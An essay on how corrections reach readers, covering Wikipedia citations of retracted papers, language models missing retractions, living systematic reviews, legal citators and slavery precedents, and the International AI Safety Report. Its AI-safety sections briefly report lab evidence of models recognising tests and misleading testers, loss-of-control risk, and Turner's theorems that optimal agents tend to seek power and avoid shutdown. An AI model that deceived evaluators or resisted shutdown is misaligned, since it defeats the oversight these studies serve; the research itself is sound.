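Anyone can add a warning to a Wikipedia article without a journal's permission, but somebody has to notice that it is missing. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the revision histories of English Wikipedia articles. Editors had added 608 of these citations before the retraction and another 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text. These 845 citations needed fixing, and about a third of them were still unfixed in October 2024.

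The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or nearly 3.7 years. It was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as fixed only if editors removed it or put a warning in the main text. They did not count warnings that a program called RetractionBot adds to reference lists, so a reader who checked the references could have learned of a retraction sooner. Editors also tended to fix flagged citations faster. Citations to papers with more academic citations took longer to fix, which is unfortunate because readers are most likely to trust those papers.

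When editors did act, they usually deleted the citation, removing 464 and annotating 103. Some removals may have had nothing to do with the retraction, because the method counts any lasting deletion, including those made while rewriting a page. Deletion protects readers from the retracted paper, but people who have seen its claim elsewhere won't learn from Wikipedia that the paper was retracted.

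### Whether language models pass on the warning

Many people now ask a language model to find or summarise research, and the model may leave out a warning that the journal has published. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted before October 2023, and asked whether each had been retracted. The models ran offline, so their answers could draw only on their training and the text supplied. They answered no in 82 to 88 per cent of cases. When they answered yes and gave detailed reasons, the reasons were usually wrong.

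The models were prompted to answer from the title and abstract, which may have made them less likely to use what they had learned in training. Consistent with this, they often replied that the supplied text did not mention a retraction. The result may therefore understate what they had learned, but it still shows reasonably well what happens when somebody pastes in an old copy of a paper and asks about it.

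In a comparison set of papers from eight journals, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 55 times in about 49,000 answers. That set happened to include three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models recognised these as retracted in eight of nine attempts.

Tools that search the web do better, but not reliably. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Each tool was asked five questions about each paper, the first requesting an overview of the topic and the last asking why the paper had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. The three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five right for any paper. The scoring was strict, since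 an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

MIT Technology Review found similar problems in June 2025, in an article reposted by beSpacific. Its reporters asked two research tools, Consensus and Elicit, questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus relied on 18 of the papers and Elicit on five, and neither tool noted the retractions. Consensus has since added retraction data from several sources. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better, especially when they check the web.

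Whether a warning gets noticed seems to depend largely on where it is. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay compares how several search tools handle retracted papers. He reports that Undermind often mentioned the retraction when its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, but failed to mention it when that word was missing. OpenAI's and Google's deep research tools, which search the open web, found the retraction through a Retraction Watch post.

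Publishers make this harder by labelling retracted papers in different ways, as Caitlin Bakker of the University of Regina points out in the same MIT Technology Review article, copied in the AI Incident Database. Unmarked copies also remain on preprint servers and other websites. A note about a single claim is even harder to notice, because an erratum doesn't normally change the paper's title, and a tool that relies on the title would miss it.

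## Living reviews, which are rewritten as evidence arrives

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question by a stated method and often pools the results statistically, in a meta-analysis. Researchers who publish a living review commit to continuing this work and rewriting the review as the evidence changes. Readers may overlook an erratum, but anyone who opens the latest version of a living review will see the corrections in the text.

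### From standing search to stopping rule

A living review begins with a search that the reviewers keep repeating. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews in health care, expects its living review teams to monitor new research continually. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) reports that the team reviewing electronic cigarettes as an aid to quitting smoking searches every month.

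A living review needs a rule for when new evidence justifies an update. *A Living Database of HIV Implementation Research (LIVE Project)* plans a search every six months. If the team finds nothing, it will record the date and report that it found nothing. If it finds studies that are unlikely to change the results, it will extract the data but not redo the meta-analysis. If the new findings are critical for guidelines, it will redo the meta-analysis with every study to date and publish the result in a journal.

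The protocol *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis* has a simpler rule for a review of a class of drugs. Its researchers will check for new evidence every three months and update the review only if that evidence would substantially change the findings. This saves work, but a reader of a two-year-old review can't tell whether the researchers have found nothing important or have stopped looking. Recording the date of each empty search, as the HIV researchers plan to do, would solve this with little effort.

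Each update produces a new, dated version. The e-cigarette review first lists newly found studies in its version history, then includes them in its results at the next full update. Two successive versions can therefore differ only in the list of studies found. Updates can also change a review's scope. Cochrane's review of convalescent plasma, which is plasma from people who have recovered from an infection, began in 2020 as a review that also covered hyperimmune immunoglobulin, another antibody treatment. By 2023 immunoglobulin had its own review.

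During the pandemic, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a short alert if a living review's conclusions were unchanged and a "major update" if they had changed. The journal's review of face masks had reached its eighth alert by 2022, and a major update in 2023 was labelled as the last.

Authors also need a rule for when to stop updating a review. Under the reporting standard *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, they should state their plan or say that they have none. They might stop because the evidence is conclusive, the question matters less to the people who asked it, they expect no new studies, or they run out of money. In *Respiratory and Cardiovascular Health Effects of e-Cigarette Substitution*, a protocol for two living reviews outside Cochrane, the team expected its funding to end in September 2023. If it found no more money,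 it would ask at least two members to volunteer for a final year of updates. If nobody could, it would publish the work as an ordinary review.

### How many are kept up to date

De Silva and colleagues examined all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19 in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and only four had been updated more than once. Six reviews had a fixed schedule of updates every four to six months, but only one of those six was updated on schedule.

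The team then took the 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still officially living and compared them with a list of relevant trials kept for Australia's COVID-19 guidelines. Of 241 trials, the reviews had included or excluded 118, listed four as awaiting assessment, and did not mention the other 119. Most of these 119 had appeared after the latest version of the review, but 49 came out between its submission and its publication.

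De Silva and colleagues also interviewed six authors, who between them had worked on 14 of the reviews. They described losing funding, returning to their normal jobs as the emergency passed, and screening many poor studies but learning nothing new from them. Cochrane's editors also caused delays. They published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later were published that quickly.

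Most of the authors thought their conclusions still held despite their old searches, and they may be right. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 ordinary Cochrane reviews from 2010, 293 of which had been updated by June 2017. Among the 204 updated reviews with a meta-analysis of the main outcome, only eight changed their conclusion. Six of the 12 updated COVID-19 reviews reported a changed conclusion, but that share may be high because authors waited for a conclusion to change before updating.

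Only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode, on the antiviral Paxlovid, let readers see evidence found after publication, through a public spreadsheet. One author who believed their review needed no more updates complained that "nobody knows what we are thinking". An abandoned living review may be more misleading than an ordinary old one, because the label leads readers to expect that somebody is still tracking the evidence.

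Cochrane did better than most. De Silva and colleagues cite two surveys of living reviews. One, led by Z. Chen, found that about a quarter of 64 COVID-19 reviews had an update, and the other, led by Q. Zheng, found that 38 per cent of 213 reviews on all topics did. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* summarises a third survey, of 76 living reviews with 279 publications, a median of two each. Among those with a set schedule, 42 per cent had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None had a notice of retirement.

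Even the median of two overstates how often the reviews reported findings. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* breaks down the same totals, and 31 of the 279 publications were protocols, which are plans for a review and contain no findings. There were 184 full or partial updates, so a minority of teams must have produced most of them.

### Surveys that named authors revise

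Physics had living reviews before medicine did. Bernard Schutz, then a director at a Max Planck institute in Germany, launched the online journal *Living Reviews in Relativity* in 1998. Its editors invite experts to write a survey of their subject, which may exceed 100 pages, and to revisit it every few years. There is no standing search for new research and no formal trigger for an update. The authors judge what is important, and only they can make or approve changes.

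The *Update Guidelines* on the older website of Living Reviews in Relativity described two kinds of change. Authors could make small additions and corrections as a "fast-track" revision, which one editor checked. The journal marked each revision in the article, and a pop-up window showed the original wording. A major update went through full peer review and counted as a new publication. The contents page then linked only to the latest version, though readers could reach older ones through the article's history.

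The journal recorded small changes more precisely than large ones. Living Reviews' *Change Log* (2013) for one major update lists a "substantial revision of most sections", a new co-author and an increase in references from 247 to 495, and links to the 2006 version. To find out which claims from 2006 the authors had abandoned, a reader must compare two very long articles.

Updates can also be slow. In 2024 the journal announced new versions of two surveys, replacing editions from 2014 and 2018. *Living Reviews* (Frankel, 2025) quotes Hiranya Peiris, a physicist on the editorial board, as saying that some articles on great topics "have not been updated in forever". When one survey's authors died, the editors debated and decided that nobody else should revise it. They can commission a new survey, but the old one stays as it was. An editor could have added a dated note to it without altering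 the original text.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI safety has a large review that its authors revise on a schedule. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an assessment of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. An interim report came out in May 2024. The first full edition, by 100 AI experts, followed in January 2025, and the second, with more than 100 contributors, came out in February 2026.

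A yearly report soon proved too slow, so in October 2025 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published *First Key Update*, a shorter report on AI capabilities and their implications for risk. The best systems now solved over 60 per cent of the problems in a standard set of software tasks, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. They scored about 26 per cent on a very hard exam covering more than 100 subjects, while models from early 2024 had scored under 5 per cent. There was also early laboratory evidence that models could recognise when they were being tested and produce answers that misled the testers. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November.

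The Key Updates are in some ways closer to annotation than to rewriting, because they are dated and leave the January text unchanged. But they are separate reports that a reader has to find. The highlights of the first describe how AI has changed since January and do not list the sentences in the January edition that readers should now disregard.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a full rewrite of the previous edition and marks its changes in several places. It opens with a page of developments since that edition, its introduction has a passage on changes, and individual sections have their own updates. The most useful updates give the old position beside the new one. For example, the section on how AI works explains that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more training data, whereas recent gains increasingly come from further training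 after that initial stage and from more computing power when the model is in use.

Elsewhere readers learn what is new but not what it replaces. The update on loss of control (scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control) reports better capabilities and more evidence of deception in experiments, but not whether any judgement in the 2025 edition was mistaken. Most changes in a fast-moving field probably do reflect new facts, but to judge how far to trust the authors' next forecast, readers need to know which earlier statements were wrong when written.

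A change of measure can also look like a change of view. In October 2025, the first Key Update said leading systems could complete coding tasks that take a person over two hours. Four months later, the opening summary of the 2026 edition put the figure at about half an hour. The figure fell because the measure was stricter, not because AI had become worse at coding. The first figure is for tasks that systems complete half the time, and the second is for tasks they complete "reliably". Both figures are now far out of date.

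Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They have not withdrawn what they wrote about those subjects, and the 2025 edition is still their fullest account of them.

Someone who looks up an earlier edition may not learn of later ones. The British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* has a notice that the publication "was withdrawn". The only reason given is that the report has moved to its own website, which will have updates and future editions. A reader used to journal notices could easily mistake this for a retraction. The page for the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, is clearer because it names the January 2025 edition and links to the same website. Neither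 page can help someone who still quotes from a copy of the report saved in 2025.

### What a newcomer gains and a returning reader loses

A newcomer in 2012 who wanted to learn what was wrong with the arsenic life paper had to find the paper, eight comments, a response and two replications. A living review would have combined all of that into one current account. This is a large advantage, especially for readers who would never have looked for the criticism.

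People who learned the old claim are worse off. If the authors delete it without explanation, a returning reader may not notice, and one who does may not know whether they refuted it or cut it for space. Wikipedia's editors create the same problem when they remove a retracted paper without comment.

A version history helps if it keeps the old text, dates the change and gives a reason, but many leave out the reason. *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2023), a chapter in Cochrane's handbook, requires authors to report changes clearly. Yet in four of the 12 updated COVID-19 reviews, authors didn't say whether the conclusions had changed. De Silva and colleagues suggest summarizing the main changes in the abstract, where people who never open the history would see them.

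Software can show what changed between two versions of a review, but it can't show why unless someone wrote the reason down. LiveCoMS, a journal of computational molecular science, has a better approach in its guidelines, *Perpetual Reviews*. Authors keep their reviews on GitHub, which stores every version of a file, and the journal asks reviewers of a revision whether the authors have "removed outdated material and qualified information that has been disproven or contradicted". Authors can remove an old benchmark score, since few people will still rely on it, but they should keep a refuted claim that people still repeat and explain why it failed. That explanation amounts to a claim-level note inside a rewritten review.

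Rewriting suits work that people consult for the current state of the evidence, such as a review of drug trials or a forecasting model like the one behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It suits a founding essay less well, because other writers have quoted and criticised its exact words. If the author replaces those words, a newcomer can no longer tell whether the critics were right about the original.

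## How American law marks weakened precedents

Unlike a living review, a court opinion stays in the published reports as issued, even after later judges find fault with it. Lower courts in the same system may have to follow it even if they disagree with it. But one opinion often decides several points of law, and a later court may reject one of those rulings and leave the rest in force. A lawyer then can't accept or discard the opinion as a whole, because one ruling is no longer law and the others still bind the court.

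American lawyers have annotated weakened precedents since the early nineteenth century. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, recounts that the jurist Joseph Story had the idea of marking cases in a table with letters, such as D for doubted or O for overruled. Story's friend Simon Greenleaf compiled volumes of overruled cases. Lawyers now use a citator, a research service that shows how later courts have treated a decision. The two best known are Shepard's, on LexisNexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw, and Bloomberg Law has BCite. Citators typically mark a case with a symbol, often coloured, and a short phrase describing any negative treatment, meaning a later decision that overrules, limits, criticises or declines to follow it.

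### What a later court can do to a ruling

An opinion binds later courts through its holding, the ruling on a point of law that the court needed to decide the case. Other remarks are dictum, which a later court may find persuasive but does not have to follow. A lawyer can therefore sometimes set aside a troublesome passage by showing that the earlier court could have reached its result without it.

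A court overrules a holding when it declares that the holding is no longer law. Only the court that issued the holding, or a higher one, can do this. If it rejects one of a decision's holdings and leaves the others alone, it overrules the decision in part. Judges elsewhere can only criticise a holding. In 1998, for example, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts rejected a test for wiretap applications from *United States v. Dorfman*, a decision by a federal trial court in Illinois. The criticism gave other judges a reason to doubt the test but had no formal effect in Illinois.

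Courts more often distinguish a precedent, which means they leave it in force but find that the new case has different facts or needs a different rule. They can also limit it by confining the holding to narrower circumstances than its wording suggests. Scientific journals have no notice equivalent to either. Errata, expressions of concern and retractions all address possible faults, whereas a court that distinguishes a ruling may think it entirely correct and only be recording where it stops applying.

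### One decision in three citators

In 1994 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, decided *Mulhall v. Advance Security*. In 2003 it overruled part of that decision in a footnote to *Manders v. Lee*. A federal trial court later cited a different part of *Mulhall* and added the standard phrase "overruled on other grounds", which means that the overruling did not concern the point being cited.

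Kirschenfeld looked the case up in three citators in early 2015. KeyCite gave it a yellow flag, and the most negative entry was a trial court opinion that had "declined to follow" it. Shepard's gave it a yellow triangle and listed the same opinion first, with the phrase "criticized by". Both phrases described the trial court's opinion accurately, but neither referred to the overruling, which may have appeared further down the two lists of 14 and eight negative entries. Bad Law Bot, a program from the research company Fastcase that searched opinions for standard phrases such as "overruled on other grounds", listed the overruling first.

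Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, says a red flag there means that a case is no longer good for at least one point of law. By that definition *Mulhall* should have had one, but the flag applies to the whole decision, so readers might have avoided the parts that are still good law. The phrase "overruled on other grounds" does not identify the grounds either, so a lawyer has to open the 2003 footnote to learn which part of *Mulhall* failed. Some newer citators make this easier. In the one from the software company Clio, each flag links to details of the later case, so the lawyer can read how the court treated the point.

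The services differed more sharply on *Reed v. Reed*, a state decision. KeyCite showed no flag, while Shepard's showed a red symbol and the phrase "overruled in part by", which Kirschenfeld judged correct after reading the later opinion.

A wrong phrase can also hide who weakened a case, which matters because a lawyer can often persuade a court to discount one trial judge's disagreement, but not a Supreme Court decision. In *Brandenburger v. Thompson* (1974), a federal appeals court accepted an exception to the usual rules on lawyers' fees. The Supreme Court then disapproved that exception in a different case, as a trial judge noted in 1975. KeyCite labelled the trial judge's opinion as disagreement with *Brandenburger*, although the judge was reporting that the Supreme Court had removed its basis. Shepard's used "questioned by", which it defines to include this situation.

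### How often the labels are wrong

Kirschenfeld's detailed comparison covered only 17 cases, all chosen because the two main services described the same later opinion differently. Shepard's was accurate in 11 and KeyCite in nine. A larger 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary, began with 73 decisions published in January 1984 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States. Hellyer collected 357 pairs of a decision and a later opinion citing it, where at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled the treatment negative. He then read the later opinions himself.

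All three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, according to Kristina Niedringhaus's Jotwell review of the study. They agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), which quotes Hellyer at length to promote a rival citator. The sample leaves out every citation that all three services agreed was harmless, so it makes disagreement look more common than it is across all citations, though lawyers use citators mainly to find negative treatment.

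Hellyer judged that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two-thirds. The omissions involved unpublished opinions, which may matter less to lawyers. The services had more trouble deciding what a later court had done than finding its opinion. Hellyer showed the three companies his results before publication and answered some of their criticisms in the article.

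The worst mistakes concerned four decisions that the US Supreme Court had later overruled. Each service mislabelled at least one, and one mislabelled three. Hellyer also traced how such mistakes spread to other entries. One possible route is the label "overruling recognized by", which citators use for an opinion that reports an earlier overruling. If an editor has recorded the overruling itself as "distinguished by", the citator has no overruling on file for the later opinion to recognise, and that opinion's label may be too mild as well.

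Hellyer's conclusion that the citators cannot be both reliable and idiosyncratic is a little too strict, because some opinions fit more than one label. For *Dorfman*, Kirschenfeld accepted both "criticized by" and "rejected by", and Hellyer himself marked some relationships as ambiguous. But whether the Supreme Court has overruled a case is seldom a matter of opinion, and the citators presented all their labels as fact.

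Language models might do some of this work. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested four models on 239 of Hellyer's relationships, excluding ambiguous ones and those whose later opinions they could not get from a free public database. The models labelled each one, first using five broad categories and then using a longer list like those commercial citators use. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad categories, with 79.1 per cent correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the longer list, with 67.7 per cent.

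These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65 per cent on the broad categories. The models did worse on the rarer labels, which matter more to a lawyer. Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 relationships in which the earlier ruling had been invalidated. GPT-5-mini recognised two of the six plain overrulings and none of the nine cases labelled "questioned by".

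The second figure is close to the share that Hellyer's results imply for Shepard's and KeyCite, but the tasks differed. The models received cases that were already paired, whereas a citator's editors must find the later opinion among a very large number of others. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models received the whole opinion or only the relevant paragraphs. All four models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

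Demir and Canbaz also propose scoring mistakes by severity, with a penalty of four points for treating an invalidated case as neutral and one point for confusing "criticized" with "invalidated." This would be a sensible way to judge any annotation system, since a reader who mistakes a mild warning for a slightly stronger one is only slightly misled.

In one error they describe, the model misclassified an opinion citing *Kail v. Heckler*. The court had corrected a claimant who read that decision too broadly, but the model treated this as the court narrowing the decision itself. An annotator of a philosophical essay could easily make the same mistake by recording a refutation of some reader's exaggerated version as a refutation of the essay.

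### Decisions about enslaved people

Citators depend on later courts to say that a precedent's standing has changed. Many decisions from before the Civil War concern enslaved people as property, and courts have never gone through them to decide what survives the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865. The appellate reports of the fifteen slave states alone contain almost 11,000 such decisions, many of them on routine questions about contracts, wills or loans.

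In *Citing Slavery* (2020), Simard found hundreds of opinions from the previous three decades in which judges cited decisions connected with slavery, usually as good law. The opinions came from courts in 30 states and the District of Columbia, the US Supreme Court, and nearly every federal appeals court. In 1994, for example, Mississippi's highest court cited a dispute over the inheritance of enslaved people to show that a contract to leave property by will is valid, although the contract in that dispute would now be void. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis flagged such decisions for their connection with slavery.

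Courts did not mention the connection to slavery in 80 per cent of the citations Simard reviewed. Ziff (2023), in *Citation, Slavery, and the Law as Choice*, describes a 2004 case in which the Supreme Court of North Carolina quoted an 1852 decision on "fair dealing between man and man" and changed the last words to "[persons]". The court did not mention that the 1852 dispute was about who owned a woman.

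Some of these precedents are unsafe to use. In 1910 Colonel Charles Johnson lent a collection of documents to the North Carolina Historical Commission and kept the right to reclaim it. Nearly a century later, when his descendants asked for it back, the state argued that the loan had ended at his death in 1923 and the documents now belonged to the state. It relied almost entirely on *Largent v. Berry*, an 1856 decision about property that one person holds for another, in which the property was an enslaved person. In 2012 the state's appeals court found that *Largent* reflected special rules for transferring a slave from parent to child and did not apply to loans in general. The 1856 court may have stated the law of its day correctly, but a reader who missed the context would think its ruling was much broader than it was.

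Simard also started the Citing Slavery Project, a website that lists these decisions and the recent opinions that rely on them. *The Precedential Weight of Slavery* (Simard 2023) uses citation data to estimate that about 18 per cent of all published American decisions are slavery decisions, cite one, or cite an opinion that does.

The estimate measures how far these decisions reach through the citation network, not how much of modern law depends on them. An opinion may cite a precedent in passing, or for a point unrelated to slavery. Simard also found that courts cite these decisions about as often as other decisions of the same age from the same courts, so a comparable set of old decisions on another subject might have a similar reach.

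A case can still influence the law indirectly. In *Townshend v. Townshend* (1848), a Maryland court struck down a will that would have freed the people John Townshend had enslaved. His relatives argued that he was under an "insane delusion" because he believed God would punish him if he did not free them. Courts across the country still use the insane-delusion rule to invalidate parts of wills, and few mention where it came from. Simard thinks hostility to freeing slaves probably influenced the Maryland judges, which would be a reason to re-examine the rule.

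### The Bluebook rule and its critics

Simard proposed that research databases flag decisions about enslaved people and that lawyers label these decisions when citing them. The editors of *The Bluebook*, the standard guide to American legal citation, adopted the labeling proposal in their 2021 printing. Under rule 10.7.1(d), an author adds "(enslaved party)" to the citation if an enslaved person was a party, and "(enslaved person at issue)" if the case was about an enslaved person who was not a party. For other cases involving enslaved people, the author adds a suitable description. The announcement of the change, reproduced in WisBlawg's *Bluebook Revises Rule for Citing Cases Involving Enslaved Persons*, mistakenly omitted the "not" from the second instruction, which removed the distinction between the two labels.

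Labels such as "(enslaved party)" describe the facts of a dispute but don't indicate how to read its rulings now. *The Bluebook* already had a label that gave the legal position of *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision in which the Supreme Court denied that Black Americans could be citizens. JSH's *What Are You Signaling* notes that the previous edition used the case to illustrate "superseded by constitutional amendment".

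The law professors William Baude and Stephen Sachs made this objection in *Citing Slavery in the BlueBook*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy before the rule appeared. They accept that some slavery decisions are bad authority, because the judges stretched the law to protect slavery or because the issues were specific to slavery. But showing this takes an argument about the particular decision, and a blanket label may distract from that argument. Lawyers cite *Wiscart v. Dauchy*, for example, for an ordinary point about when the Supreme Court may review lower courts, and its authority on that point is no weaker because the property in dispute included people. The same kind of label would also go on *Somerset v. Stewart*, the English decision that declared slavery illegal there.

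Ziff replies that the label is useful because it prompts people to do the analysis. To add it, a writer must read the case and notice its connection with slavery, and may then ask whether the ruling still applies. A reader who sees the label has a reason to check. Ziff suggests that roughly this happened in *Largent*, where the state's brief described the facts and the judges looked more closely.

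But *Largent* supports Baude and Sachs at least as well. The state's lawyers knew and clearly said that the case was about an enslaved person, but they still misunderstood what it meant for their argument. The judges found the mistake by studying the law of 1856. A label might have led them to do so, but it could not have shown them that the rules for slaves and documents were different. The useful annotation would have been that *Largent* applies only to transfers of enslaved people from parent to child.

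The rule may also lead writers to hide a connection it was meant to reveal. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cancelling Citations*, the law professor Josh Blackman predicted that authors would stop citing the labelled decisions for fear of seeming to promote them. Ziff agrees that citations would fall but welcomes this, because many are probably unnecessary and relying on such decisions can be demeaning. Ziff suggests, for example, that a lawyer who needs authority for North Carolina's rule against common-law marriage could cite *Garrett v. Burris* (2012) instead of *State v. Samuel* (1836), which held that an enslaved couple had no valid marriage, for reasons no court would now accept.

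*Garrett*, however, cites *Samuel* for that rule, so a lawyer who follows the suggestion will still rely on *Samuel* indirectly, with no label. Baude and Sachs had warned of this "laundering", and Simard concedes that the labelling rule covers only direct citations. The change would spare readers the offensive source, but it would also make the origin of the marriage rule harder to trace. It would at least preserve the undisputed part of the law, since North Carolina can refuse to recognise common-law marriage without adopting *Samuel*'s views on enslaved people.

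Even a short factual label can favor one side of a dispute. *The Bluebook*'s model entry puts "(enslaved party)" after *Dred Scott*, but Dred Scott had gone to court to establish that he was free. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bluebook Adopts Rule Requiring Slavery Parentheticals*, Blackman points out that the label adopts Chief Justice Taney's conclusion, which the dissenting judges and the Scotts rejected. A defender could answer that it records the status in which the decision left him. But "(suit for freedom)" would have been just as short without settling the disputed question, and the rule already allows a descriptive label when neither of the two standard ones fits.

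The rule applies to fewer writers than its wording suggests. The editors of *The Bluebook* put it only in the rules for academic writing, not in the simpler set for practising lawyers and judges. Many courts require lawyers to follow *The Bluebook*, but Ziff concludes that this generally means the simpler set. Simard's article was about judges and litigators, so the rule does not cover the people whose citations prompted it. Ziff wants courts to adopt the rule themselves, and agrees with Baude and Sachs that it suits academic writing poorly.

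There is little evidence of compliance, even among scholars. Simard's 2023 article labels *Townshend* as the rule requires. Ziff's article puts "(enslaved party)" after *Samuel* in one footnote but omits it in another, and cites *Largent* without a label, though readers won't miss the connection to slavery because the text discusses it at length. Both authors support labelling, so their two articles can't show what other scholars do. The 80 per cent figure doesn't help either, since it concerns courts and predates the rule.

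### Authority to settle a point and a duty to check

When the US Supreme Court overrules one of its own holdings, that holding stops being the law, even if every law professor thinks the Court made a mistake. A lawyer can often rely on the word "overruled" without examining the reasons behind it. Journal editors have no such power over scientific findings. A retraction can't make a claim false, and ten of the arsenic paper's authors kept defending their data after *Science* retracted the paper. Similarly, a committee could declare an AI forecast no longer credible, but that wouldn't change whether the forecast turns out to be right. Annotations on such claims therefore have to persuade readers by the reasons they give.

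Even in law, this authority covers only the points that judges choose to address. If a court overrules a decision without mentioning a later one that depends on it, the later decision has no negative treatment on record. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw tip of the week checking cases with KeyCite* describes an "overruling risk" icon for such decisions. Few scientific notices similarly flag papers that rely on a retracted result. Shepard's also has phrases for warnings that have themselves become doubtful. In LexisNexis' *Shepards Editorial Phrases Alphabetical List*, the signal is neutral instead of red when the opinion reporting that a precedent has lost its force is itself now questionable.

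Lawyers also have a professional duty to check the cases they cite. The American Bar Association's model rules require competent representation, including thoroughness and preparation, and Kirschenfeld thinks that citing a case without reading it almost certainly breaches this requirement. Lawyers who skip the citator risk a reprimand from the judge, disciplinary action or a malpractice claim. Scientists face no comparable penalty for overlooking a published criticism, and most later papers that cite a criticised article don't cite the criticism.

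Kirschenfeld uses this duty to question whether citators are worth their price. If a warning only means "read the case", it adds nothing for a lawyer who already had to read it. That is a fair complaint about a bare yellow flag. But a lawyer who reads all of *Mulhall* will not learn of the 2003 overruling, because the judges wrote the opinion nine years earlier. A citator is useful because it leads the reader to the later decision, even when it mislabels that decision.

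The duty also gives lawyers a reason to look for the flags, which a research database can show beside the case. Readers of a disputed essay have no such duty, and they won't see the author's corrections beside the text if those are on another website. It is less clear how well the legal arrangement works in practice. Kirschenfeld knew of no study of how lawyers use citators, and some evidence suggests that many accept citator companies' claims of reliability without much question.

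## Alex Turner's warnings on his own power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has attached warnings to his own work on power-seeking. He stands by his proofs but no longer thinks they reveal much about the AI systems that companies train. His harshest warning is at the top of the post it concerns, but the paper with the same results has no warning on its conference web page.

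The proofs concern instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that superintelligent AIs might seek power for this reason, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned part of the thesis into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper for the major machine learning conference NeurIPS. Turner explained an earlier version on LessWrong in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

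### What the theorems prove

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are simple mathematical models of an agent making choices. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent can see which. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is everything on the screen. At each step the agent takes an action, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and that action. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

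The discount rate, written γ, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. When γ is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A policy is optimal for a reward function and discount rate if no other policy earns a higher discounted total.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They imagine drawing a reward function at random, calculate what an optimal policy would earn from a given state, and average this over all possible draws. If V*(s, γ) is the optimal total from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, then

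POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change. The fraction converts a total over many steps into something like an average reward per step.

Turner's post illustrates this with a small game. At the start, an agent can eat candy or wait. If it waits, it can eat chocolate or hug a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are end states, which the agent can never leave. Every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

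The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), because n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest point is one gap below 1. A single reward averages 1/2, the better of two averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. An agent's POWER is therefore 1/2 after eating the candy, which leaves it stuck with one end state, and 2/3 after waiting, when it can still choose between two.

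Whether waiting is optimal depends on the discount rate. If the agent cares only about the next step, waiting is optimal for half of reward functions, because the waiting state and candy are equally likely to have the higher reward. If the agent cares enough about the future, nearly all of its reward comes from the end state where it settles. Each of the three end states is equally likely to be the best, and two can be reached only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions.

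The published theorems don't need evenly spread random rewards. Suppose a reward function gives candy 0.9, chocolate 0.5 and the hug 0.2, so that a patient agent eats the candy. Waiting is optimal in four of the six ways to assign these numbers to the three end states. The theorems generalise this count. If the futures available after waiting include a relabelled copy of those available after eating candy, then, under some further conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour waiting as favour candy. This is what the paper means by "most" reward functions.

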